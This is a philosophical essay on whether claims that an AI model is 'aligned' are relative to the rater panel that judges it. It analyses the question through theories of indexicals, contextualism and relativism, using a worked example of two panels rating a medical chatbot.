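# Whether Evaluator-Relative AI Alignment Claims Are Indexical Rather Than False

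## What "aligned" means when a group of raters is the judge

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave in line with human intentions or values. People who build, test or regulate these systems often say "this model is aligned." Much of the evidence for this claim comes from groups of people who read a model's answers and accept or reject them. When one group accepts what another rejects, it is unclear what people mean by calling the model aligned. The claim may simply be false, or it may work like a sentence containing "I" or "here". Philosophers call these words indexicals because what they refer to depends on who is speaking, and where.

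Suppose a chatbot, M, answers patients' questions about their health. Its developer and a hospital agree on a set of test questions and a pass mark of 75%. A panel of ordinary users judges 84% of M's answers acceptable, and a panel of doctors judges 61% acceptable. Ada, who works for the developer, looks at the users' ratings and says, "M is aligned." Ben, who reviews software for the hospital, looks at the doctors' ratings and replies, "No, it isn't." Both of them know all the figures. The same panels also rate two other models, N and K.

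| Model | Approval by users | Approval by doctors | Reaches 75% with |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 84% | 61% | users only |
| N | 78% | 79% | both |
| K | 70% | 55% | neither |

An evaluator is whatever judges a model's outputs, such as a person, a group, another AI system or a testing body. The users and the doctors are rater pools, which are defined groups whose judgments someone collects and combines. A pool's approval rate for a model is the share of the model's test answers that the pool judges acceptable. Ada's sentence is a plain claim because it names no evaluator. "M is aligned for the users" names one, so it is a relativized claim. Ada and Ben disagree only about M, since N passes with both pools and K fails with both.

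### Outputs and motives

Ada and Ben both define alignment in terms of outputs, so whether a system is aligned depends on how its outputs compare with what somebody wanted. Other definitions concern what the system is trying to achieve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the literature contains many definitions, some of them incompatible. A common one covers a system's goals and values as well as its behaviour. But scientists know little about what goals or values today's systems have, if they have coherent ones at all, so in practice current research deals only with behaviour and uses the working definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

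Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gives the best-known motive-based definition, which calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." Suppose A buys apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts A as aligned because it was trying to do what H wanted. More knowledge would make A a better assistant without making it more aligned.

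The same chatbot can count as aligned under one kind of definition but not the other. M might be trying to help every patient and still lose the doctors' approval because it knows too little about drug interactions. M would then be aligned with the patients by Christiano's definition but fail Ben's test. Conversely, a system with motives nobody wants could produce answers that every panel likes, so approval rates are at best indirect evidence about motives.

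Defining alignment by motives instead of outputs still leaves it relative to someone. Christiano's definition depends on who H is, and a system that is trying to do what the developer wants may not be trying to do what the hospital wants. The Singapore formula is relative too, though less visibly, because "as intended" leaves out who does the intending. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several possibilities, defining a misaligned system as one that tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, "depending on the context". That last phrase comes close to a theory of what "misaligned" means, though the report does not develop it into one.

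Output-based definitions also differ from definitions by consequences. The doctors in the example judge the text of an answer, not what happens to the patient afterwards. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that harmful results cannot by themselves show that a system was misaligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If nobody fixes the intention beforehand, almost any bad result can be called "unintended" afterwards, and the charge of misalignment becomes hard to refute. Großmann's remedy is to fix the target in advance. Ada and Ben have done that with their questions, panels and pass mark, so neither can accuse the other of changing the standard afterwards, but they never settled which panel counts.

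### One place or two

Grammarians and logicians describe the gap in terms of places. A predicate is what remains of a sentence when you remove the names. "Ada is asleep" leaves "… is asleep", which has one place to fill, and "Ada is older than Ben" leaves "… is older than …", which has two. Once every place is filled, a speaker can use the sentence to express a proposition, which is something people can believe, assert or deny, and which has a truth value (true or false). "Ada is older than" expresses no proposition because one of its places is still empty.

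"Aligned" looks like a one-place predicate in "M is aligned". The test that Ada and Ben ran measures something with two places:

M is aligned for P if P's approval rate for M reaches the pass mark.

The condition is a_P(M) ≥ 0.75, where a_P(M) is pool P's approval rate for M. M meets it when P is the users (0.84) but not when P is the doctors (0.61).

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, compares treating this sort of relation as a simple property to asking whether a building is intrinsically on the left or right side of the road, whichever way anyone is travelling (*2-Place and 1-Place Words*, 2008). His main example is attractiveness, which people tend to treat as a feature of the person they admire, ignoring the admirer's part in it. He also shows that fixing one place of a two-place predicate turns it into a one-place predicate, which programmers call currying. If P is fixed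 as the users, "aligned for the users" is an ordinary property that M and N have and K lacks. If P is fixed as the doctors, only N has the resulting property.

Ada and Ben can agree that M is aligned for the users and not aligned for the doctors. These relativized claims are compatible, and both are true. Neither of them disputes any fact about the ratings, so the puzzle concerns only the plain claim that M is aligned. Yudkowsky describes such cases in two ways that he considers equally valid: everybody shares one two-place function, or each speaker uses a different one-place function under the same name. Either description works for tracking who likes what, but which one is correct matters a good deal for deciding what Ada asserted. On the first description, her sentence leaves one place unfilled, while on the second it is complete but differs in content from the sentence Ben denied.

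Besides the evaluator, the plain claim omits the pass mark, the choice of test questions and the date, which matters because people's standards change. Lowering the pass mark to 60% would make M pass with both pools. Raising it to 80% would make N fail with both, while M would still pass with the users. The example holds these other factors constant so that only the evaluator varies.

### How the raters entered the definition

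The idea that alignment is alignment with someone is as old as the practice of training chatbots on human ratings. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, first defines an AI as aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless, which seems to make alignment a property of the AI alone. An appendix then defines alignment as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank possible outcomes, and describes the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless towards a particular person or group. The appendix lists questions this leaves open, including which agents an AI system should be aligned to (such as users, developers or humanity) and how to combine their rankings if there are several.

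Askell and colleagues conclude that a single AI very probably cannot be maximally aligned with any two different people, Ada and Ben included, because any two people have some conflicting desires. If one person wants help with a bomb to use against others, the assistant must fail somebody. This conclusion does not carry over to alignment that only requires reaching a threshold, where conflict between evaluators has to be checked for case by case. N reaches 75% with both users and doctors, although the two pools surely disagree about some of its answers. The appendix is closer to Christiano than to Ben in allowing that a maximally aligned agent may act against someone's desires because of a mistaken belief.

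OpenAI used human raters' preferences both to train InstructGPT and to judge it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT by retraining its language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's outputs. OpenAI trained a second model to predict which outputs the contractors would prefer, then trained the language model to produce outputs that the second model scored highly. In the main test, the contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

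Ouyang and colleagues describe the people behind that figure under the heading "Who are we aligning to?" The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, so the researchers' preferences also influenced the model. OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, but they did not represent everyone who uses language models or everyone affected by them. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have shown that the technique can align a model to a specific reference group for a specific application. They do not claim that any of these people are the right source of preferences, and they say that aligning a model to everyone's preferences at once is impossible.

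That claim is carefully relativized. The paper's abstract more loosely describes earlier models as "not aligned with their users", although the users did not do the rating. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor reading a prompt may misjudge what its writer intended. They also hired a second set of contractors, who had produced no training data and preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first set. This is some evidence that the result extends beyond that group, but both sets came through the same vendors, and their agreement gives little reason to expect a panel of doctors to agree too.

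The instructions raters receive matter as much as who the raters are. During training the contractors put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluations the researchers told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The same raters can therefore reach a different verdict when their instructions change. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) builds its account of alignment data on the distinction between deciding which qualities an aligned model should have and interpreting those qualities when rating, which different people often do. Under a prescriptive approach, detailed guidelines fix one interpretation, and disagreement among raters counts as error. A descriptive approach leaves the interpretation to the raters and treats their disagreement as information. If the hospital gives its doctors a long rulebook, much of the 61% reflects the judgment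 of whoever wrote it, and "aligned for the doctors" identifies the evaluator only roughly.

Kirk and colleagues take the phrase "empty signifier" in their title from the political theorist Ernesto Laclau. It means a term with no fixed reference, which different groups can rally behind because each gives it its own meaning. They think "alignment" works much like that, since hardly anyone objects to it in principle, but the agreement lasts only as long as the term stays abstract. Laclau contrasts the empty signifier with a floating one, which takes its meaning from the context. Ada and Ben may each have said something definite if "aligned" is a floating signifier, but perhaps neither has if it is empty. The analogy does not settle which kind it is, because Kirk and colleagues want clearer documentation of datasets and do not offer a theory of what sentences mean. It also fits slogans about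 "human values" better than it fits Ada, whose claim rests on a number and a pass mark.

### Alignment as a relation

By 2026 several authors had made the relational view explicit. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, calls alignment a "relational and evaluative judgment" and borrows a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Misalignment can arise because the system's formal objective misses the real goal, because the principal cannot observe or check what the system does, or because several principals want different things. Misalignment is always indexed to a particular principal or set of principals, so a model can be well aligned relative to one and misaligned relative to another, and M appears to be a clear example.

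LaCroix goes further and argues that alignment *simpliciter* is incoherent for sufficiently complex systems. By this he means complete alignment in every respect and for all relevant principals. He allows that narrow systems, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, come much closer. His argument supports only the weaker claim that no complex system can satisfy everyone completely, because values conflict. A standard that nothing can meet still makes sense, so "M is completely aligned for everyone" is intelligible but false. It also isn't obvious that Ada meant a claim that strong.

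The health case also shows the difference between a principal, who is someone the system is supposed to serve or someone it affects, and an evaluator, who judges its outputs. Users can be both, but Ben may regard the doctors as better judges of what serves the patients, who often cannot tell a sound answer about dosage from a plausible one. Ada and Ben would then agree on whose interests count but disagree about who can recognise them. LaCroix's second source of misalignment, the principal's inability to check, covers this situation and gives Ben a reason to say that Ada is wrong, not just that she is looking at a different panel.

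Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, also start from the premise that alignment is a relation between two things, and ask what should be aligned to what. They find three answers in the literature. Some researchers want a system's measurable behaviour to match its developers' intentions. Others want systems, in the settings where people use them, to avoid worsening harmful social trends. A third group wants future, far more capable systems not to pursue goals that would lead them to take control from humans. These aims can conflict. For example, reducing a model's fabrications helps with the first, but someone worried about a takeover may object that it makes the system more competent without making it safer.

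So two people who disagree about whether a model is aligned may be using one word for two concepts. But Ada and Ben both mean the first of the three concepts, or something near it, and both apply it to the same answers. Their claims can still differ in meaning, because Jha and colleagues define the first concept by saying that an AI is aligned if it does "that which we want it to do", and "we" is an indexical in the strictest sense. It refers to one group when Ada says it and another when Ben does.

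Ada and Ben could merge the panels to get a single verdict, but the merged panel would be a third evaluator, and somebody would have to choose its weights. Suppose they average the two approval rates, giving the users a weight w and the doctors the rest. M's combined rate is 84w + 61(1 − w), which reaches 75 only if w is at least 14/23, or about 61%. With equal weights M scores 72.5% and fails. Merging can also hide how the panels differ. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still predicts the overall 50–50 split perfectly. They conclude that any claim to represent people's differing preferences must state whose preferences define success.

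That is sound advice for anyone writing a new claim. Ada has already made hers, though, and Ben has denied it. There are four possible verdicts on the pair of them:

- One of them is wrong. A single evaluator or standard settles every use of "aligned", whoever is speaking. If that evaluator is the panel of doctors, Ada's claim is false however much the users like M.
- Both are right. On this view, contextualism, the situation in which each of them speaks supplies an evaluator, so Ada has said that M passes with the users and Ben that it fails with the doctors.
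- Neither says anything true. Perhaps the plain claim attributes to M a property that nothing has, which is the view called error theory, and Ben's reply takes the same property for granted. Or perhaps both sentences are unfinished, like "Ada is older than".
- The answer depends on who assesses them. According to assessor relativism, Ada asserts and Ben denies one and the same proposition. Someone who judges by the users' standard is then correct to call it true, and someone who judges by the doctors' standard is correct to call it false.

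## How context could supply the missing evaluator

Contextualists think Ada and Ben can both be right because each sentence takes its evaluator from its context of use. The context of use is the situation in which someone utters the sentence, including who is speaking, when, where and for what purpose. But neither Ada nor Ben named a panel of evaluators. Contextualists therefore have to explain how a panel became part of what each of them said, and why it was the users in Ada's case and the doctors in Ben's.

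### Character and content

The usual starting point is the theory of words like "I" in David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989). Kaplan distinguishes two kinds of meaning. The content of a sentence is the proposition a speaker expresses with it on a given occasion. The character of a word is the rule people learn when they learn the word, and it determines the content in each context. For "I", the rule is that it refers to the speaker or writer. In *Indexicals* (1996), John Perry imagines Natasha telling Joey "I am right and you are wrong", and Joey answering with the same words. Joey's sentence has the same character as Natasha's but a different content, and it contradicts what she said.

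A character is a function from contexts to contents, and the content of a sentence is a function from circumstances (ways the world is or might have been) to truth values. Kaplan uses the sentence "I do not exist" to show why the two steps must stay separate. Nobody can say it truly, but what Kaplan says with it would have been true if he had never been born. To evaluate the sentence's content in that imagined world, we take the speaker from the actual conversation and ask whether he exists in the imagined world, rather than searching that world for a speaker.

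"Local" follows a looser rule, something like "belonging to the place in question". "The local beer is good" can be true when the speaker is talking about one town and false when the speaker is talking about another. If "aligned" works in a similar way, its character is a rule of this form:

In context c, "x is aligned" says that a_P(x) ≥ 0.75, where P is the evaluator that c supplies.

With the users as P, Ada's claim is true, and with the doctors as P, so is Ben's denial.

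Separating context from circumstance also affects what we should say about cases that never happened. Suppose the developer had hired a panel of nurses instead of users, and the nurses had rejected M. Would what Ada actually said have been false? If "aligned" contributes the evaluator as directly as "I" contributes the speaker, her claim would not have been false, because her context had already fixed the users as the evaluator and only their opinion of M matters. If the claim does seem false in that case, "aligned" must contribute a description such as "whichever panel the developer hires". Ada's remark can plausibly be understood either way, but "I" can only be understood the first way.

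### A constituent that no word names

An indexical such as "I" is a word in the sentence, but no word in "M is aligned" stands for the users. Perry's best-known example of this is "It is raining". In the version in Martí's *Unarticulated Constituents Revisited* (2006), Luisa checks the forecast for Paris, where she and Klaus are about to spend the weekend, and tells him "It's raining!" She means that it is raining in Paris, although no word in her sentence refers to Paris. Perry calls such an element an unarticulated constituent of what the speaker says. On this model, the users are an unarticulated constituent of Ada's claim.

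Linguists and philosophers disagree about how the unspoken element becomes part of a sentence's meaning. Jason Stanley argues that the sentence's grammar contains a silent item, much like an unpronounced pronoun, and that context gives it a value as it would for "he". François Recanati thinks listeners often add material that the grammar does not require in order to make sense of a remark, a process he calls free enrichment. Martí defends a position close to Stanley's. For "aligned", the dispute is about whether English grammar requires an evaluator or listeners add one to make sense of the claim.

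A more radical reply is that the place is not part of the sentence's meaning at all. *The Myth of Unarticulated Constituents*, by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, argues that "It's raining" means only that it is raining. People look for a location because it determines what interests them about rain, such as whether they get wet and whether the roads are slippery. Similarly, "M is aligned" might mean only that M is aligned, and Ben might ask "for whom?" because the hospital's decision depends on the answer.

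This reply weakens contextualism about Ada less than it first appears to. Cappelen and Lepore also believe that speakers assert many things besides what their sentences strictly mean, so they can agree that Ada asserted that M passes with the users. They would only deny that the reference to the users comes from the meaning of the word "aligned".

### Testing the word

One simple test is whether speakers can add the evaluator aloud. They can say "aligned for the doctors", just as they can say "local to Paris" or "raining in Paris", but they cannot attach a similar phrase to "I". The test is weak because a sentence can allow such a phrase without needing it. People can say "Mary danced in the kitchen", but Recanati argues that "Mary danced" is complete without a place, even though every dance happens somewhere.

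In "aligned with the patients," the word "with" normally introduces the people whose aims the model serves, and a speaker can add "according to the doctors" to name the judge. Jha and colleagues argue that alignment is a binary relation because, in ordinary English, "x is aligned with y" means that x and y agree. That meaning requires something for x to agree with, but it does not obviously require a judge.

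Vallée (2006), in *Insensitive Enough Semantics*, argues that the meaning of "local" directs listeners to a place, but nothing in the meaning of "Steel is strong enough" directs them to what the steel is strong enough for. In his view, they supply a purpose only because the remark would otherwise be pointless. By that standard, "aligned" resembles "local" in directing listeners to a target, but resembles "strong enough" in not directing them to an evaluator. Ada and Ben, however, define alignment as approval by a panel, so the evaluator is part of what the word means for them.

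Sentences with "every" provide better evidence. The linguist Barbara Partee's example is "Every sports fan in the country was at a local bar watching the playoffs", which people naturally take to mean that each fan was at a bar near their own home. The place varies with the fan, which semanticists call a bound reading. "Every vendor says its model is aligned" also has a bound reading. If each vendor tested its model only on its own customers, the sentence can report this correctly, with a different evaluator for each vendor. "I" never varies in this way. In "Every vendor says I am honest", it refers to the speaker of the whole sentence.

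The verb "says" complicates this test because it brings in the vendors' own conversations, each with its own context. "Every hospital in the region runs an aligned chatbot" avoids this problem. If each hospital consulted its own doctors, the sentence can apparently be true even though no single panel approved all the chatbots. The linguists Condoravdi and Gawron list two other ways that words like "local" and "imminent" get their missing element: from the situation and from earlier in the conversation. "Aligned" allows both. Ada's remark relied on the situation, and in "The doctors spent a week testing M. It isn't aligned", the first sentence provides the evaluator for the second. Stanley's silent item would explain all these readings, but Recanati attributes similar ones to free enrichment, so they do not settle which account is right.

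The most disputed test for whether a word is context-dependent uses reports of what someone said. In *A Tall Tale*, Cappelen and Lepore propose that people in a different context cannot report what a speaker said by repeating a context-dependent word. If Sarah-Jane says "I went to Ottawa", Rich cannot report this as "Sarah-Jane said that I went to Ottawa." Vallée finds the same with "local". If Richard says in a conversation about London that the local bars are great, someone in Petaluma, California, cannot tell people there that "Richard said that the local bars are great." But Cappelen and Lepore find that "tall" can be repeated. If someone calls Rudolf tall in a conversation about giraffes, others can report that the speaker said Rudolf is tall, even if they don't know what kind of animal Rudolf is.

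Suppose Ben tells the hospital's board, which cares only about the doctors, "Ada said that M is aligned." The board will probably conclude that Ada was talking about the doctors' ratings, and Ben will have misled it. Yet his report doesn't seem false in the way Rich's does. If the board knows that Ada works from users' ratings, Ben's words convey her claim accurately. "Local" is similarly flexible. "Ada said she went to a local bar" can mean a bar local to Ada or to the person reporting it, whereas "I" in an English report always refers to the reporter.

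Cappelen and Lepore also test whether separate true claims can be combined into one. If "Yesterday John left" and "Yesterday Bill left" were each said truly, but on unknown days, nobody can infer that "Yesterday John and Bill left" is true on any day. But they think that people who hear Mount Everest, the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the Empire State Building separately described as tall can truly say that all three are tall. Suppose Ada truly says "M is aligned", thinking of users, and Ben truly says "N is aligned", thinking of doctors. The board, looking at the doctors' ratings, would reject "M and N are both aligned", because M has only 61%. Someone could defend the sentence by explaining that M passed with users and N with doctors. Claims using "aligned" therefore seem harder to combine than claims using "tall", though easier than claims using "yesterday".

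Cappelen and Lepore conclude from such tests that "tall" does not depend on context at all, though they know most of their colleagues consider this absurd. Leslie (2007) defends a moderate contextualism against the tests. If a test classifies "tall" wrongly, its result is weak evidence about whether "aligned" depends on context. Judgments about "aligned" are also less firm than those about "local", because "aligned" in this sense is a recent technical term and its users learned it in different fields. Together, the tests rule out only the view that "aligned" works just like "I", and they support the view that context can supply the evaluator. The bound readings are the best evidence for this.

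### Whose panel?

The speaker doesn't choose whom "I" refers to. As Kaplan points out, someone who says "I" refers to himself even if he points at somebody else or believes he is somebody else. Words like "that" and "he" require something more to fix their reference, typically a pointing gesture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on indexicals describes the reference of "I" as automatic, but not the reference of "that".

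Ada has not rated any answers and isn't describing her own reaction to M, so her claim doesn't fit the most obvious automatic rule for "aligned", which would be to supply "for the speaker". People often speak from someone else's standpoint. Capraru's *Objective Truth in Matters of Taste* repeats an exchange from the linguist Peter Lasersohn in which Mary asks how Bill liked the rides at a fair. John calls the merry-go-round fun and the water slide slightly too frightening, without adding "for Bill". The truth of John's answer depends on whether Bill had fun, not on whether John did.

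Under other possible rules, the evaluator is the one the speaker intends, the group under discussion, the listener's default or the pool used in training. These rules often pick the same evaluator, but they can pick different ones. Suppose Ada repeats "M is aligned" to the hospital's board. She is thinking of the users, but the board has spent the morning discussing the doctors' ratings. A reporter in the room assumes that "aligned" means acceptable to the general public, and the developer trained M on ratings from contractors who belong to neither panel.

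| What fills the slot | Evaluator | Ada's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's intention | Users | True (84%) |
| Group under discussion | Doctors | False (61%) |
| Listener's default | Doctors for the board, the public for the reporter | False for the board, unknown for the reporter |
| Pool used in training | Contractors | Unknown |

If the speaker's intention determines the evaluator, contextualists get the verdict they want on the original exchange with Ben. But this makes it too easy to be right, because Ada could privately choose whichever group likes M best. A natural remedy is to count only intentions that the audience could recognise, which would exclude Ada's before this board. An audience can sometimes recognise an intention without the speaker pointing to or naming anything. Kaplan notes that someone can shout "Stop that man" without pointing if only one man is running. Similarly,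 a developer with a single panel may not need to mention it.

If the evaluator is the group under discussion, "aligned" works like a pronoun that refers back to something mentioned earlier. This suits John's answer about Bill and Ada's appearance before the board. But Ada and Ben's original exchange was a single conversation, and if it supplied one evaluator, Ben denied exactly what Ada asserted and one of them was wrong. Contextualism therefore implies that both were right only if it includes a rule that can give two speakers different evaluators in the same exchange. Such a rule faces the objection of lost disagreement, which is that it turns an apparent dispute into two compatible remarks.

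Capraru develops a version of contextualism in which speakers share a standard. When two people with different tastes argue about whether bittersweet chocolate is tasty, it counts as tasty by their shared standard only if it is tasty to both of them, and as non-tasty only if it is non-tasty to both. Otherwise it counts as neither. The philosopher Keith DeRose would say that in such a case neither speaker's claim is true or false. Capraru objects that both claims are false, because the chocolate is neither tasty nor non-tasty by the shared standard.

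Applied to the two panels, such a standard counts N as aligned and K as non-aligned, but leaves M unclassified. Ada's claim about M is then false. Ben is also wrong if "No, it isn't" means that the shared standard counts M as non-aligned, but he is right if it means only that M has not met the standard. The second reading fits a pass mark better, because anything that does not reach a pass mark fails, so Ben seems to be right under the shared standard. This result depends on requiring both panels to approve. If either panel's approval were enough, Ada would be right.

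Capraru also argues that true assertions normally help people who act on them. A hospital that buys M because Ada called it aligned will expect its doctors to be satisfied, which is a reason to let the listener's default fill the slot. But a press release has many readers, and patients, doctors and investors may each expect a different evaluator. Cappelen and Lepore accept a similar result for assertions in general. They think a speaker asserts indefinitely many things with one utterance, and that which things these are depends partly on the people who report or think about it. That may be tolerable in conversation, but a hospital needs to know which of these assertions it can hold the developer to.

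The pool of contractors used in training has the advantage of being documented. But Ada may know nothing about those contractors, and Ben certainly was not denying that they liked M. The training pool therefore works better as a definition that researchers adopt openly than as an account of what people already mean.

*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) adopts a definition of that general kind, though for the data used to test a model. It starts from a collection of triples, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The "reference" that chooses between the responses can be a population of human raters, a set of expert rules or another model. Changing the collection changes what the model has to align with, even if the reference stays the same, because comparisons about mathematics and comparisons about safety set different targets. The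 paper concludes that a claim about alignment can be only as broad as the collection that the test questions represent.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) recommends "indexing" claims to the level at which researchers collected the evidence. In its tests, adding the same scaffold (supporting structure around a model) raised one model to the top score on one measure and left another model's score unchanged. A claim about M alone may therefore not hold for the product that patients use. But advice to index a claim does not show that it was already indexical. If Ada's context supplied everything she left out, her sentence would be complete without the advice, though still hard for outsiders to interpret.

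### The law of non-contradiction

In her lecture slides *AI and Value Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Katja Maria Vogt raises a more basic objection to letting the evaluator vary. She considers the proposal that a language model's answers should match the values of whoever operates it. If that means matching every individual operator's outlook, she objects, the proposal amounts to relativism, which she describes roughly as the view that all beliefs are true. Relativism then appears to violate the law of non-contradiction, since operators have contradictory beliefs.

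Vogt's own statement of the law of non-contradiction forbids contradictories from both being true of the same thing at the same time "in the same respect". "M is aligned for the users" and "M is not aligned for the doctors" concern different respects, so the law allows both to be true. A contradiction would require the same panel's approval rate to be both above and below the pass mark.

The step from the design proposal to relativism is also doubtful. A company can build a system to serve each customer's values without believing that every customer's values are correct, and contextualism about one word does not imply that all beliefs are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on relativism distinguishes global relativism, on which everything is relative, from local forms limited to a particular subject. Global relativism invites the charge of refuting itself because it must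 apply to itself, which local relativism need not do. The entry does allow a broad definition on which contextualism about "aligned" counts as relativist, since it treats an apparent one-place predicate as a two-place predicate with a hidden parameter, but that kind of relativism breaks no law of logic.

Vogt's objection has more force against what an operator-aligned model may say about things other than alignment. Suppose one operator believes that two drugs are safe to take together and another believes they are not. A model that tells each of them what they already believe will contradict itself, and one of its answers will be false. Both operators may approve of their answers, so the model can be aligned for each of them, but whether the drugs are safe together doesn't depend on the operator.

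### When the speaker has no evaluator in mind

Ada and Ben each had a panel in mind, but many people who call a model aligned do not, and some are repeating what others told them. Perry describes a party at which Natasha hears someone say in French that they do not understand English, but does not see who is speaking. She understands that the speaker does not know English, but she cannot tell which guest the remark is about. A patient who reads "M is aligned" in a brochure may likewise understand only that M satisfies whatever evaluator the writer meant. If the patient repeats the sentence, the claim can be relative to that same evaluator, provided the writer had one in mind.

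Sometimes the vagueness is useful to the speaker. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that in public debate "alignment" suggests moral harmony between machines and human values, while researchers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a system fits recorded preferences. The paper uses the term "glosslighting" for benefiting from the familiar meaning of a term and retreating to the technical one when challenged. This doesn't require a plan to deceive, because a company's staff may sincerely mean the narrow sense while the company profits from the broad one.

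In this case the words have several definite meanings, and different audiences pick up different ones. Perry notes that context helps listeners choose a meaning for an ambiguous word, whereas with "I" they still need context after the meaning is settled, to tell who is meant. A reader of the brochure may need context for both purposes, to work out which sense of "aligned" the company is using and whose approval it is talking about. The rule for identifying the evaluator also affects how easily the company can retreat. If the company's private intention determines the evaluator, it can always answer that it meant the 84% from users. If a reasonable reader's understanding determines the evaluator, the company may have claimed something that the users' ratings cannot support.

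A speaker may also have no evaluator in mind, not be repeating anyone and have no group under discussion. Recanati's examples suggest that when context doesn't supply an unspoken element, a sentence may still express a proposition or may express none. A weatherman hears an alarm connected to rain detectors all over a territory and shouts "It's raining!" without knowing which detector set it off. He says, correctly, that it is raining somewhere. But if someone says "John is short" and context supplies no comparison class, Recanati thinks the speaker expresses no proposition. Martí adds that such contexts may be hard to find, because speakers and listeners can compare John's height with their own.

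If "aligned" worked like "raining", a speaker with no evaluator in mind would be saying that M is aligned for somebody. That is true, since the users approve of M, but it is a weak claim, because a developer could make it true of almost any model by finding one sympathetic panel. This reading also does not fit Ben's denial, because Ben knows that the users approve. "Aligned" is more like "short", because the choice of standard matters too much for "aligned by some standard or other" to be worth asserting.

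Even so, the lack of a chosen evaluator may do no harm when all the plausible candidates agree. Kirk and colleagues expect less disagreement about extreme cases than about marginal ones. Raters are likely to assume that a language model should not seek to harm life or property, even if their instructions don't say so. Someone who calls a murderous system "not aligned" hardly needs to say for whom. If the users and the doctors are the only serious candidates, the same goes for "N is aligned", which is true for both panels, and "K is aligned", which is false for both. But the panels disagree about M, so someone who calls M aligned with no evaluator in mind has not yet said anything that the panels' ratings could make true or false.

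## Whether the plain claim is false, incomplete or true

Some people who call a model aligned mean something definite that involves no evaluator. A patient who reads "M is aligned" in a brochure may take it to mean that M is good and safe to consult, whoever is judging. Context can't supply an evaluator here as it did for Ada, because the patient didn't have one in mind. If alignment exists only relative to evaluators, the patient has made a mistake, and philosophers disagree about what kind. They usually approach the question through physics, because people spoke for centuries as if motion and simultaneity were absolute, and both turned out to be relative.

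### Motion and simultaneity

Before Galileo, people thought that an object either moves or doesn't. Galileo taught that it moves only relative to a frame of reference, which is whatever an observer treats as fixed. A passenger asleep on a ship is at rest relative to the ship and moving relative to the shore, and neither description is more correct.

Einstein reached a similar conclusion about time. Paul Boghossian's *Relativism about Morality* retells Einstein's thought experiment about a man in a railway car who sends beams of light towards the front and back walls. For the man, the beams hit the two walls at the same moment. For someone on the platform, the back wall is moving towards its beam and the front wall is moving away from its beam, so the light hits the back wall first. Neither observer is wrong, because separated events are simultaneous only relative to a frame of reference.

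Suppose someone who had never heard of frames of reference said "The Earth moves." The sentence might be false, because the speaker meant absolute motion and nothing has it. It might be incomplete, because the speaker gave no frame. Or it might be true relative to a frame the speaker didn't state.

A contextualist would call the plain claim true and treat it as elliptical, meaning that it is short for a longer sentence that names a frame. In *What is Relativism?* (2006), Boghossian accepts this account of "A is to the left of B", because anyone who can use the phrase knows that left and right depend on a point of view. He rejects it for "moves" and "simultaneous", because people used these words well without knowing that frames mattered, so they had no reason to intend the longer sentence. Boghossian's *Three Kinds of Relativism* adds that if "simultaneous" had always meant "simultaneous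 relative to a frame", Einstein could have reached his theory by studying what words mean, and it would not have been such a surprise.

### Harman's appeal to charity

Gilbert Harman, a philosopher who defended moral relativism, also thinks that the old judgments about motion could be true, even if their speakers meant nothing about frames. His proposal concerns truth conditions, or what the world must be like for a judgment to be true. On Boghossian's reading, "The Earth moves" expresses an absolute thought, but the thought is true if the Earth moves relative to the appropriate frame. Similarly, Harman thinks we should count a judgment that an act is wrong as true if the act is wrong in relation to a certain moral framework, typically the speaker's own.

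Harman argues mainly from charity. If we gave the old judgments absolute truth conditions, we would have to say that everyone who ever described something as moving was mistaken, which he considers "mean-spirited". He adds in *Relativism, Truth, and Testing* that people who judge motion respond to relative motion "whether they realize it or not", so it makes sense to count them right when they describe that relative motion correctly.

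The philosopher Stephen Stich finds this hard to assess. In *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?*, he objects that people don't ordinarily assign truth conditions, and asks what the assignment is for and what makes one better than another. He says his own grandmother would have no idea what Harman meant. Harman replies that grandmothers are quite good at telling whether somebody's judgment about motion is right. He also suggests narrowing the dispute by using two labels. T1 never applies to judgments made by people who believe in absolute right and wrong, while T2 applies to judgments that are correct relative to the speaker's framework. Both sides can then agree on which judgments are T2 and disagree only about which label should be called "true".

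Boghossian replies to Harman that even a charitable reading has to attribute some error to our ancestors. If their thoughts had relational truth conditions, they were wrong about what would make their own thoughts true, which isn't obviously kinder than saying they were wrong about the world. He also prefers a principle of humanity, which allows us to attribute errors to people only if the errors are understandable, and failing to notice frames of reference is very understandable. Finally, he thinks charity proves too much. People used to say that the soul leaves the body at death. It would be absurd to make this true by giving it a truth condition about losing consciousness, because they meant that a non-physical substance departs.

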